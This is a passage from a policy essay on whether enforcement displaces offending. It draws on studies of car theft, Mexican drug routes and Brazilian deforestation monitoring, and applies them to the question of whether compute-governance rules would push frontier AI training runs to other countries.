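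Lojack had a different effect in the United States, where thieves couldn't tell which cars carried it. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) found that it was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller one in the rest of the state. Owners without the device also benefited, whereas in Mexico owners of the same Ford models in neighbouring states were worse off.

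### Drug routes around a crackdown

Drug traffickers have large profits, steady customers and many roads to choose from. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, examined how they responded to government crackdowns. President Felipe Calderón's National Action Party (PAN) led Mexico's campaign against trafficking, and crackdowns were more common in towns with PAN mayors. Dell compared towns where the PAN narrowly won the mayoral election with towns where it narrowly lost, because the outcome of such close races is close to random. Simply comparing places with and without crackdowns would mislead, since governments tend to act where they expect trouble.

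To predict where the drugs would go, Dell modeled Mexico's roads as a network in which every trafficker takes the shortest route from a producing area to a US border crossing or a major port, while avoiding any municipality where a PAN mayor has narrowly won. Each time such a mayor takes office, some of the shortest routes change. She checked these predictions against police seizures, which she had not used to draw the routes.

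When a municipality gained a predicted route, the value of Mexican-produced drugs seized there rose by about 18%. The chance of at least one seizure in a given month went from 5.4% to 7%, and the chance of a drug-related killing went from 4.8% to 6.2%. If police had simply been searching harder in those places, they should also have seized more cocaine, which mostly enters Mexico elsewhere and follows other routes, but they did not. Dell also assigned the narrow PAN victories to municipalities at random 1,000 times, and the real result was more than three standard deviations above the average of the random results. When she extended the period to include elections up to 2010, however, the rise in the value of seizures was no longer statistically significant.

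Dell's 18% is the growth in seizures on the new routes, not the share of traffic that moved, and it is unrelated to the 18% for car theft. Dell did not estimate the share that moved because there are no data on the amount of drugs moved along each route before a crackdown or on how seizure rates changed during one.

One of her side results matters for how researchers look for displacement. When she repeated the analysis with a simpler rule that counted every municipality next to a crackdown as a possible destination, much like drawing a ring around it, she found no significant rise in seizures or violence. She found displacement only when she looked in the places where a trafficker trying to save money would go.

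The crackdowns did more harm where they took place than through displacement, though. Municipalities where the PAN narrowly won had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 residents than those where it narrowly lost, apparently because the crackdowns weakened the gangs in control and rivals fought over their territory. By Dell's rough calculation, this direct effect was about 30 times larger than the violence that moved elsewhere, although her model probably misses some of the displaced violence.

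Coca growing has a similar history on a larger scale. Campaigns against it in Bolivia and Peru in the 1990s shifted cultivation to Colombia, and eradication in Colombia in the 2000s shifted it back. Total cultivation did not change. Dell points out that such histories are only suggestive, because it might have grown without the campaigns.

### Why thinly spread displacement is hard to see

Economists also object to how criminologists have tested for displacement. Santiago Tobón, one of the Bogotá researchers, gave an example in an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Suppose there are 100 hot spots with ten crimes each, and police target half of them and eliminate the crime there. The drop of ten crimes per targeted hot spot is easy to detect. But if each of those hot spots has 20 neighbouring streets and its ten crimes spread evenly among them, each street gains only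 half a crime. An evaluator could easily report a large, significant fall in the hot spots and no significant change nearby, even though the police had not prevented any crime.

Blattman and colleagues think this problem affects much of the research. The typical hot spots study had fewer than 30 treated places, and some studies measured the surrounding areas only after the extra policing had ended. Blattman and colleagues also distrust results that look suspiciously precise. In an earlier version of the main hot spots review, eight of 13 estimates for nearby areas had less than a one in a thousand probability of arising by chance, a level that even the Bogotá experiment never reached.

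Blattman and colleagues suspect that some studies handled clustering badly. Nearby streets tend to have similar crime levels, and in a dense experiment they often end up in the same comparison group. Thousands of streets can then provide only as much information as a few dozen independent areas. To account for this, Blattman and colleagues reran their lottery thousands of times on a computer to see how often chance alone would produce results like theirs. Had they ignored the problem, they would have reported large and highly significant displacement in Bogotá, so poor statistics can produce a false finding of displacement as easily as one of diffusion.

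In a reply on his blog, the criminologist Andrew Wheeler argues that Blattman judged the older studies by a method they hadn't used. When a method adds up all the crimes in an area, its precision depends on the number of crimes, not the number of streets. Otherwise a researcher could gain precision just by dividing the same streets into individual addresses. Wheeler still thinks most of the older studies were probably too small to detect spillovers, but he adds that this wouldn't explain why they so often find diffusion.

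His own formula shows how far each side is right. It compares the change in one area with the change in a comparison area, and the standard error is the square root of the sum of the before and after counts in both areas. In an invented example, crime in a hot spot falls from 30 to 10 while a comparison hot spot stays at 30. The four counts add up to 100, so the standard error is 10. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level needs a change of about 16, so the fall of 20 is significant. All 20 crimes move to the surrounding zone, which goes from 200 to 220 while its comparison zone stays at 200. That test needs a change of about 47, so the study would find no significant displacement even though all 20 crimes had moved.

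If ten identical studies were pooled, crimes in the surrounding zones would rise from 2,000 to 2,200. The test would need a change of only about 149 to detect the displacement. The economists' objection is therefore strong against a single small study but weaker against a review that combines dozens. Small samples alone should also produce errors in both directions, whereas most tests in the hot spots review leaned towards diffusion. Selective publication could explain part of that imbalance, as could offenders moving beyond the areas studied, and pooling corrects neither problem.

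The Bogotá study alone doesn't overturn the reviews. It measured the effect of extra patrols on nearby streets with a combined index of crime and perceived risk, where negative numbers mean less of both. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.110 to 0.124 standard deviations, which just includes the earlier hot spots review's average of −0.104. The researchers acknowledge that many of the Bogotá streets were not hot spots in the American sense, though they saw the same pattern when they looked only at the worst streets.

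### What makes moving worthwhile

A trial in Medellín, Colombia, involving some of the same researchers, gave a different result. Car theft fell by about 56% where police patrolled more, and it also fell at nearby hot spots. The researchers estimate that it fell by about 11% across the city. Tobón, in *Placed-based interventions, police trust and crime*, attributes the difference to offenders' motives and how concentrated the profits are. Most homicides in Bogotá had no lasting motive, so preventing one didn't move it elsewhere. Car thieves in Medellín had a lasting motive but few good places to steal cars. Property offenders in Bogotá had a lasting motive and plenty of other streets that were nearly as good, so they moved.

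This explanation was made after the fact and draws on two cities, but it fits the model, in which offenders move only if the gain lasts and m is low. It also shows why the type of crime is a poor guide to whether offenders will move. Car thieves in Medellín did not move even to the next hot spot, while car thieves in Mexico crossed a state border because they could find the same Fords there without the transmitter.

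## Two views on whether large AI training runs would move

People who study AI regulation disagree about whether large training runs are more like property crime in Bogotá, which had many other places to move to, or car theft in Medellín, which had few. Some think a monitored developer would have almost nowhere else to go, because there are so few places to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Others think it would have many options, because companies rent out computing power across borders and keep building more of it abroad.

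Neither side has measured the cost of moving. Both infer it from how the industry works.

### Why a training run may be hard to move

Egan and Heim (2023) made an early case for monitoring through cloud providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to have these providers check their customers' identities as banks do, an idea Microsoft had also put forward. They argued that providers would know about most large training runs before they started because of how customers buy that much computing power. Providers charge by the hour for each chip, so they can easily add up the total. An order big enough to matter costs tens of millions of dollars, and the customer usually has to negotiate it with sales staff and reserve thousands of scarce chips in advance, preferably in one place with fast connections between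 them.

Egan and Heim also expected few borderline cases. Most customers use far less compute than any likely threshold, and a handful use at least that much. A provider could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold without bothering many customers. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the level of GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time and had cost an estimated $50 million to train.

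Heim and colleagues compared companies that host frontier AI training with airlines and banks, which governments already require to identify their customers and keep records. Far fewer companies can host frontier training than run a bank. Heim and colleagues also wrote that, with current technology, a large training run needs its chips physically close together.

A site for a large training run is hard to overlook. If 10,000 chips, enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, draw one kilowatt each including cooling, the site needs 10 megawatts. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide. US technology companies owned most of them, and only a minority held AI chips. A regulator could check every site on a list of that length.

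Building a new site somewhere with less monitoring means buying chips from a supply chain that depends on very few companies. Nvidia leads the market in chip design, TSMC of Taiwan dominates manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make advanced chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

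The existing chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, counted the regions, or clusters of data centres, where customers of the six largest cloud providers could choose to run their work in October 2023. Of the 187 regions, 101 offered GPUs, the type of chip most developers use for AI. China had 27 of these GPU regions, the United States had 22, and the rest of the world had 52. Only nine regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training common AI models. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

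The census counted regions rather than chips, and it left out private data centres and Google's own AI processors. Estimates of total capacity show even greater concentration. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. All other countries share the remaining tenth.

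A developer that wanted to leave both countries would have to compete for that tenth, but a tenth of a very large total may be enough for the one run it needs.

### Newer versions of the argument

More recently, researchers have studied whether monitoring would still work if customers tried to avoid it. Banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split theirs into smaller ones to avoid being reported, an offence called structuring. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) consider the AI equivalent and conclude that cloud providers could probably detect it in practice.

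They aim to delay training rather than prevent it. Training a frontier model typically takes about 100 days, and they assume no developer would accept more than 18 months. If avoiding detection made training take three years or more, they would count the monitoring as effective, because other developers would have better models by then. This would be discouragement in Clarke and Weisburd's sense, and it would work whatever the size of the fine.

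Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a more difficult opponent, a government determined to hide what it is doing. They divide the problem into checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and checking that nobody is doing large-scale computing they haven't declared. For both tasks they propose six kinds of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
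- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence gathering

Baker and colleagues list satellite images only among the less robust supplements. They think any one of the six methods could verify compliance if fully developed, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses. They say states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The three methods that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff.

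An electricity meter for the whole data centre may be easier to introduce. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated data centres whose operator claimed to be running finished models but was really training a new one. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then tested eight ways of hiding a run, and only one worked. In its strongest form, that technique hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87% of these runs.

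In small-scale training, hiding the run also meant that the operator needed 93 to 267% more compute to get an equally good result. If that held for a run with a computing bill of $100 million, hiding it would add $93 million to $267 million.

Six months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for this kind of detection. Kimpson and colleagues' figures begin to fill that gap, but they come from simulated power data, and the method still requires someone to install a meter.

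### What monitoring through providers takes for granted

Seferis and Fist set out the assumptions behind their conclusion:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
2. Providers can record what hardware each job uses, for how long and with how much network traffic, without reading the customer's data.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to each other or to a central regulator.
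5. Developers want to finish a new model within about 18 months.

The assumption about shared reporting matters most for displacement. Without shared reporting, a provider can't tell whether a customer has stopped or moved to another provider. Seferis and Fist say providers have the data and could replace names with identifiers to protect privacy. The difficulty is political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure and set up an international body to run it. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers might begin on their own, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. US authorities have, however, accepted a similar exchange of information about cyberattacks.

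Identity checks on cloud customers are further along in theory than in law. In June 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS wrote that US cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or pass that information to the government, though they probably collected some information about their largest customers. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon. This came to light only because Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents. The licence requirement that took effect in November 2026 doesn't create a general duty to check all customers.

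Seferis and Fist's list leaves out whether the provider is honest. Google trains models in its own data centres, and when Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had close financial ties with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. Heim and colleagues argue that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because provider and developer both gain when the model makes progress. They recommend extra outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. This weakens the argument from concentration where it looked strongest, because some of the few companies a regulator would need to watch are also developers or have invested in them.

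### Why a training run may move anyway

A developer's engineers can rent chips on another continent without moving themselves or their customers, whereas the Jersey City drug dealers had to stand on their corners. This mobility is the core of the argument that training runs would move, and early advocates of monitoring made that argument themselves. Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, it could push customers who value privacy towards countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues added that the market could shift fairly easily because the big providers already have data centres in many countries. Some governments might even advertise light regulation to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes.

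*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* comes to a similar conclusion from the engineering side. It rates provider records, basic power monitoring and the ability to cut off customers as usable today, but points out that customers can switch to providers in less regulated countries.

Closing one route can also make another more attractive. Companies in China that want advanced American chips have been able to rent them in third countries or in the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, argues that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage these companies to try renting inside the United States. He thinks they have mostly preferred third countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily on its own soil. If so, customers already choose locations partly to avoid monitoring, though this is Tan's inference and information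 about rentals inside the United States is scarce.

Gomes makes the broadest version of the claim. He argues that when governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to foreign providers, informal channels and smuggled chips, and the authorities then know less than before. His main concern is access to finished models that anyone can download, but much of his evidence comes from US export controls on chips.

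That evidence probably overstates the effect of monitoring. An export ban leaves a buyer with no legal way to get the chips, so the buyer will accept a high cost of moving. A monitored developer can carry on if it meets its duties, so it has a reason to leave only if complying, or risking the fine, would cost more than moving. Gomes himself expects more activity to stay where auditors can see it if governments offer subsidised access to monitored clouds.

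Tan also reports a reason to doubt that rented capacity abroad is large enough. The best-known case involved about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which is enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. A site of that size could still host a run that the EU counts as large. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% use, 2,300 chips would reach the EU's threshold in about 126 days, well within the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow, and California's in nearly three and a half years. Blackwell chips are faster than this, so the real times would be shorter.

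The places a developer could move to are also changing. In the October 2023 census, the newest chip that the big providers offered in Indonesia dated from 2017. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported on the Blackwell chips there. A list of likely destinations can therefore go out of date in about two years. However, Tan writes that customers in China have reserved much of the new capacity in South-East Asia for five to seven years. Such contracts are far less flexible than hourly rental and leave less room for a developer that needs to move quickly.

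### How technical change affects both arguments

Monitoring based on a compute threshold can also miss developers that never move. After one company demonstrates an AI capability, others can usually reproduce it for less as hardware and methods improve. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how this steadily increases the number of people and organisations with a reason to acquire it. If, for example, the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in a little over three years, and its developer would no longer meet the EU's threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold, as Egan and Heim suggest, but they would then have to watch many more developers.

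By contrast, training compute for the largest models has been doubling about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If that continues, training runs for the newest models will stay easy to spot, while runs that reproduce older capabilities will become harder to detect. The argument from concentration is therefore strongest for the newest models, and sceptics have a better case about capabilities that are a few years old.

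The physical concentration of large training runs may not last either. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers may be able to spread a frontier run over smaller sites. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, recommend this approach for Europe, although Seferis and Fist note that experts generally think such training is less efficient.

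Counters inside chips that record how much computation the chips do could make up for some of this, but they would need 18 months to four years of development and about four more years to spread widely enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that by then chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to require the counters.

### Where the two sides disagree

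Much of the dispute concerns four points, the first of which is how well monitoring works over a wide area. The results from power meters are encouraging, but they concern a single site that inspectors already know about. Monitoring a whole country requires finding every large site first. Supporters reply that a 10-megawatt building is hard to hide and that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can help. Sceptics point out that regulators still rely on developers' own figures. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from data that providers collect, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to fool it. The same paper cites a game-theoretic analysis from the research institute RAND that recommends combining measurement with identity checks.

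They also disagree about how much gaps in coverage matter. Seferis and Fist think a gap does little damage unless somebody can finish a frontier model in it within a reasonable time. Heim and colleagues worry more, because the riskiest projects have the most to gain from finding one. The policing evidence suggests that displacement depends a lot on whether offenders know where enforcement ends, as the car thieves in Mexico did and those in the Surrey car parks probably did not. Training runs are closer to the Mexican case, because governments publish their thresholds and reporting duties, so a developer's lawyers could quickly work out where monitoring ends.

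Whether training runs would move also depends on whether other countries would host them. Data centres bring investment, and Tan expects host governments to object to American rules that cost them revenue and extend US authority onto their soil. Strict checks might also lead some of their data centres to buy Chinese chips instead, although China currently has few to spare. Supporters of the checks reply that most governments still depend on chips that the United States and its allies control. The host's cooperation matters because, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues explain, laws that cover computers abroad are hard to enforce, and the host country may resist.

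Finally, they differ on whether fines matter to companies this rich. Egan and Heim draw on the history of American banking. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report large cash transactions, and compliance was low. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, reports from banks rose sharply, and some customers became more evasive.

That episode supports both views. A modest fine changed how the banks behaved, but it also gave their customers a reason to try to bypass them. The same could happen with AI if the fine falls on the cloud provider. The provider would risk a penalty for one customer's rental fees, while the developer stands to gain the model itself. If the provider and the developer are the same company, the fine has to outweigh the value of the model to deter it.

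## Satellite monitoring and fines in the Brazilian Amazon

Brazil has mapped deforestation in its Amazon rainforest by satellite every year since 1988. In 2004 it added a system that detects new clearing in near real time, and its environmental agency, Ibama, uses the alerts to find and fine people who clear forest illegally. This is the closest existing counterpart to the system researchers propose for AI training, with remote detection over a very large area backed by fines. Enforcement reduced clearing, but collection rates for the fines were low, so other penalties probably accounted for much of the deterrent effect. A test for displacement into neighbouring municipalities found none, but clearing seems to have moved from specially protected land to land nearby.

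### From satellite image to penalty

The Brazilian Amazon covers about 4.2 million square kilometres. Landowners there may clear up to 20% of a property with authorisation, but clearing public land that the government has not assigned to any use is always illegal. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) reports that officials estimate over 90% of recent clearing is illegal. These rules are a little like the AI laws, since the activity can be lawful and the offence is ignoring the conditions.

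Before 2004, Ibama relied on its own intelligence, an anonymous hotline and helicopters with a short range. Its officers often arrived after the clearing had finished. Brazil's space research institute, INPE, then built DETER, the Real-Time System for Detection of Deforestation. The process has four steps:

1. A satellite photographs the whole region every day, at a resolution of 250 metres.
2. INPE compares images of the same place from two dates. Where forest has disappeared, it sends Ibama an alert with the coordinates. Alerts went out every two weeks at first and every weekday from 2011.
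3. Ibama officers travel to the site.
4. If they find illegal clearing, they almost always issue a fine. They can also seize or destroy equipment, seize products, or place an embargo on the land, which makes it harder to get rural credit. Civil and criminal charges may follow.

Between 2004 and 2017, INPE issued more than 70,000 alerts covering a total of about 88,000 square kilometres, according to Mullan, West and colleagues in *Estimating the Value of Near-real-time Satellite Information for Monitoring Deforestation*.

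Speed matters because the harshest penalties depend on catching somebody in the act. Tractors are expensive, so their owners remove them as soon as the work is done, and officers who come a month later have nothing to seize. The officers still have some chance of finding out who is responsible, because most people clear forest to graze cattle or to claim ownership, and so have to keep using or holding the plot.

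### Clouds as a natural experiment

Clearing rates fell by nearly 85% in less than a decade after the government launched the plan that included DETER. But during those years, soy traders and meatpackers also promised not to buy from newly cleared land, the government created many new protected areas, and farm prices became less favourable. Mullan and colleagues cite an estimate that economic conditions explain nearly half of the clearing avoided between 2005 and 2009.

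Comparing municipalities with many fines to those with few doesn't show whether fines work either, because Ibama sends officers where forest is disappearing. Assunção and colleagues found no relationship between fines and later clearing when they made this comparison, a result that could easily be mistaken for evidence that enforcement was useless.

They got around the problem by using differences in cloud cover. DETER can't see through clouds, so INPE issues no alerts for land under them, and Ibama is less likely to send anyone there. This was a serious limitation, since in an average month clouds hid 46% of a municipality's area the whole time. But cloud cover could serve as what economists call an instrument, because a cloudy year reduces enforcement in a municipality for reasons unrelated to how much people there want to clear.

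The method works only if clouds affect clearing through enforcement alone. Rain could violate this assumption, because it comes with clouds and might make forest harder to reach. The researchers adjusted for rainfall, temperature, crop and cattle prices, fixed differences between municipalities, and changes that affected the whole region in a given year. They also measured clearing with a different satellite system, PRODES, which maps it once a year from sharper images, mostly taken in the dry season, so a cloud that blocked DETER's view in March usually didn't hide the clearing from the annual map.

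The data cover 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016. There are no records of where Ibama sent its officers, so the researchers used the number of deforestation fines as a proxy. An extra ten percentage points of cloud cover meant 5.6% fewer fines that year. In the monthly data, the drop comes about two months after the cloudy month, a plausible delay for travel and paperwork.

Two further checks support the method. As expected, clouds in a later year did not predict clearing that had already happened. Cloudy years were consistently followed by more clearing from 2006 onward, but mostly not before DETER existed.

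### How much clearing enforcement prevented

Assunção and colleagues estimate that increasing enforcement by half reduces clearing in a municipality by 25% the following year. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of roughly 2% to 50%. When the researchers allowed for similarities among municipalities in the same state, the result was significant only at the 8% level. They prefer to group municipalities into smaller regions because some Amazon states are so large that places within them have little in common.

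They also simulated how much forest people would have cleared from 2007 to 2016 under different levels of fines. People actually cleared 69,500 square kilometres. With no fines, the simulated figure is 338,000, almost five times as much, and with fines at their level before DETER, it is 279,000. Saving the forest would have cost only $0.69 per tonne of carbon dioxide emissions avoided, even if Ibama and INPE had spent their entire budgets on the Amazon.

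The totals are less reliable than the 25% figure. A typical swing in cloud cover changed the number of fines by about a quarter, whereas the simulation removes all fines and assumes that each one has the same effect. It implies that without fines, nearly 34,000 square kilometres would be cleared a year, about three times what the same municipalities lost in 2006. Using a different method, Mullan and colleagues estimate an even larger saving of about 470,000 square kilometres between 2001 and 2015. There is good evidence that enforcement reduced clearing by a meaningful amount, but the exact area is unknown.

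*DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019), an earlier version of the study, estimated that halving enforcement would increase clearing by 44%. The federal government was then proposing to cut the enforcement budget by up to half. Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025) write in *DETERring more than Deforestation* that the system was gradually dismantled after 2016, particularly under President Jair Bolsonaro from 2019 to 2022. The satellites could still have found clearings in those years, but detection does not deter people if the government stops acting on it.

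### Low fine collection and heavier penalties

Gandour's doctoral thesis, *Forest Wars* (2018), gives a fine of about $3,000 per hectare for illegal clearing on public land in the Amazon, so somebody who clears 100 hectares would owe $300,000. But both she and her co-authors describe collection rates as low. If Ibama detected every clearing but collected only one fine in 20 (an invented figure), the expected fine for those 100 hectares would be $15,000, or $150 per hectare. Offenders also face legal costs and processing fees, which they may have to pay even if they never pay the fine.

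Unlike a fine, the loss of a tractor is immediate, and Ibama doesn't have to collect anything. The offender is also less able to clear more forest until he replaces the machine. An embargo works more slowly, by interfering with production and cutting the offender off from credit.

Credit restrictions also applied to whole municipalities. In 2008 the government published a list of 36 municipalities with rising deforestation. After it added a few more, those on the list accounted for 46% of all clearing in the Amazon. Landholders there faced closer surveillance, fewer permits to clear land legally and limited access to rural credit. Mullan and colleagues cite one estimate that the list reduced forest loss by 13 to 36% between 2008 and 2012. Assunção and colleagues found that the list had no significant effect of its own once they accounted for enforcement, which suggests that it worked mainly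 by bringing in more officers.

The 25% estimate therefore measures the effect of sending more officers who could use every available penalty, rather than the effect of fines alone, which serve only to count visits. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from people fearing the penalties and how much from people losing their equipment. Losing equipment resembles what happened in Jersey City, where some offenders stopped because police had taken them off the streets.

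So Brazil provides good evidence for remote detection followed by a quick inspection and a choice of penalties, but little for fines alone. Fines might work better in the case of AI, because it is much easier to collect them from a large company with offices, customers and bank accounts in the country that fines it than from somebody grabbing land in a region where ownership is unclear.

### The test for displacement into neighbouring municipalities

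A municipality might lose less forest because the people clearing it have moved to a neighbouring municipality. The 2019 version of the study tested for this by checking whether more enforcement in a municipality changed the total clearing in its neighbours the following year. The researchers defined neighbours in three ways: municipalities that share a border, the three nearest municipalities, and all those with centres within 100 kilometres, with closer ones given more weight.

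Clearing in neighbouring municipalities fell, whereas displacement would have made it rise. The decrease was statistically significant under all three definitions of a neighbour. One additional fine was associated with about 5% less clearing in the municipality itself and 7 to 9% less in its neighbours. Assunção and colleagues call the effect on neighbours contagion, which is the same thing as diffusion of benefits.

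Their explanation is that DETER covers the whole region, so no place offers a reliably lower chance of getting caught. Clouds create gaps in coverage, but the gaps move. Clearing forest takes time and money, and whoever does it has to stay on the land to profit, so a plot hidden by cloud one month will probably be visible in another while they are still there.

The test was well suited to detecting clearing that moved a short distance. Municipalities in the Amazon average roughly 8,000 square kilometres, about the size of a square with sides of 90 kilometres. Gandour found that clearing in one place raises the risk to forest only within about 50 kilometres, probably because moving people and machines through the region is expensive. The estimate for each municipality already includes clearing that moved within it, and the neighbour test should have picked up clearing that moved into the next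 one. Most of the policing studies looked only a block or two away, and there was less reason to think that this was far enough.

The test can't detect people who move their clearing several hundred kilometres away, across the border into Bolivia, or into Brazil's savanna. It also counts only the complete clearing of old tropical forest, which excludes thinning and the cutting of regrown forest.

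A more basic limit is that DETER covered every municipality in the study, so the researchers could only compare monitored places with more and less enforcement. They found that sending more officers to one monitored place doesn't push clearing into the next. Without an unmonitored region for comparison, they couldn't test whether introducing DETER in 2004 pushed some clearing out of the Amazon altogether. That question matters most for AI, because a country that starts monitoring training runs would be surrounded by countries that don't.

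The estimated effect on neighbouring municipalities is also a bit suspicious because it is larger than the effect where Ibama issued the fines, although the difference is small enough to be chance. Officers who travelled to one municipality may also have inspected sites in neighbouring ones. The fall in clearing there would then be due to extra enforcement, not diffusion.

Another possibility is the clustering problem that Blattman and his colleagues raised about the policing studies, since nearby municipalities share weather and markets, and one municipality can neighbour several others. The 2019 version didn't allow for this. The 2023 version did for its main estimate, and the standard error grew by about a third. A similar increase in the neighbour test would leave its results barely significant. However, the test is missing from the main text of the 2023 article, and the abstract no longer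 mentions displacement. The test is reasonable evidence against large-scale movement to nearby municipalities, and weaker evidence that enforcement in one municipality benefited its neighbours.

In her thesis, Gandour also reports that regrown forest in the Amazon expanded by nearly seven million hectares during the plan's first decade, and that it expanded more in places with more enforcement nearby. She suggests that offenders abandoned their plots as the risk increased. This could reflect either deterrence or displacement, because an abandoned plot looks the same in satellite images whether its owner stopped clearing forest or moved elsewhere to clear it.

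### Clearing that moved off protected land

Brazil also tried to stop deforestation by protecting more land. Between 2004 and 2014, the protected share of the Amazon grew from 38% to more than half, counting nature reserves and indigenous lands. The government deliberately put some of the new reserves in the path of advancing deforestation. Earlier reserves were often so remote that hardly anyone would have cleared them anyway, which makes it hard to tell whether protecting them prevented any clearing.

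Clearing protected land is riskier and more expensive than clearing unprotected land. The fine rises to about $3,800 per hectare, officials can double the total, and damaging a reserve can add one to five years in prison to the usual sentence. More groups also monitor protected land, including two other federal agencies, journalists and the indigenous groups who live there.

Gandour divided a large part of the Amazon into 2.9 million squares, each 900 metres across, and followed them from 2006 to 2014. She used DETER alerts within 50 kilometres of each square to measure the deforestation pressure on it, so that she could compare protected and unprotected squares under the same pressure. When nearby alerts rose by a typical amount, protected squares lost less forest than unprotected ones, by a margin equal to 26% of the average loss, so protection reduced forest loss on the land it covered.

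Gandour then simulated removing the protection. Clearing increased on the land that lost its protection, but the total for the whole area didn't change. She concludes that protection had mostly deflected clearing to unprotected land. That would be a weighted displacement quotient of about −1, meaning that displacement cancelled the entire gain.

The simulation did not follow people from one plot to another, and its result depends on her model correctly describing how pressure spreads. It also leaves out nearly half of the Amazon. Still, she had good reason to look for deflection, because someone who wants pasture doesn't need to clear forest inside a reserve if similar forest is available a few kilometres away.

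### Why the two results might differ

Enforcement across the whole region does not seem to have pushed clearing into neighboring areas, whereas protecting particular parcels seems to have displaced nearly all of the clearing. The model of moving costs predicts a difference like this, because any penalty at the destination adds to the cost of moving there.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that clearing a plot is worth 50 to someone and moving to a similar plot costs 10. The expected penalty includes seizures and embargoes as well as fines.

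| Rule | Expected penalty on this plot | Expected penalty elsewhere | Gain from staying | Gain from moving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected plot, no enforcement elsewhere | 60 | 0 | −10 | 40 | Moves |
| Protected plot, weaker enforcement elsewhere | 60 | 20 | −10 | 20 | Moves |
| Equal enforcement everywhere | 60 | 60 | −10 | −20 | Stops |

The middle row is closest to the situation Gandour studied. Without protection, the penalty would be 20 everywhere, and anyone with a gain above 20 would clear the plot. Protection stops only the people with gains between 20 and 30, and those with larger gains move. If moving cost almost nothing, protection would stop almost nobody. Gandour's unchanged total implies roughly the same thing.

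This also shows that monitoring everywhere isn't enough to prevent displacement. DETER covered land inside and outside the reserves equally, and clearing still moved. The penalties differed between the two areas, as did the number of people looking out for offenders. Displacement depends on whether the expected penalty is lower somewhere else and whether offenders know it. They can plan around a reserve's boundary because it is public and rarely changes, but they can't predict where clouds will block the satellites' view next year.

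Something similar may have happened with crops. After soy traders agreed in 2006 to stop buying soybeans from newly cleared land, farmers planted more soy on existing pasture. Research cited by Mullan and colleagues links this to more clearing for cattle at the edge of the forest. Soy farmers could take over pasture without breaking any rule, and the ranchers then needed new land.

The model fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would compare regional monitoring with marked parcels using the same method, and these two studies differ in almost everything else. One estimates the effect of more officers in a municipality, while the other simulates removing legal protection from small squares of land. The studies also share researchers and much of their satellite data, so a mistake in one could affect the other.

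If the explanation is right, monitoring AI training only in the EU or California would be more like protecting a reserve than like DETER, because the boundary would be public and lasting, and developers could look for a comparable data centre outside it. The result for neighbouring municipalities would be more relevant to an agreement that covered nearly every country with enough chips and was enforced about equally in all of them. Even then, forest clearing would be easier to police in one respect, because pasture has to stay where it is for years to be profitable, while a developer can copy a finished model out of the data centre and use it anywhere.

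### Effects on violence

People who stop clearing forest might take up another crime instead, which would be displacement to a different type of offence. Araujo and colleagues looked for this in homicides. They describe a simple model in which enforcement pushes people out of illegal clearing and into either lawful work or other crime, depending on how well each pays. Violence falls if

share who turn to other crime < violence per person clearing forest / violence per person in other crime

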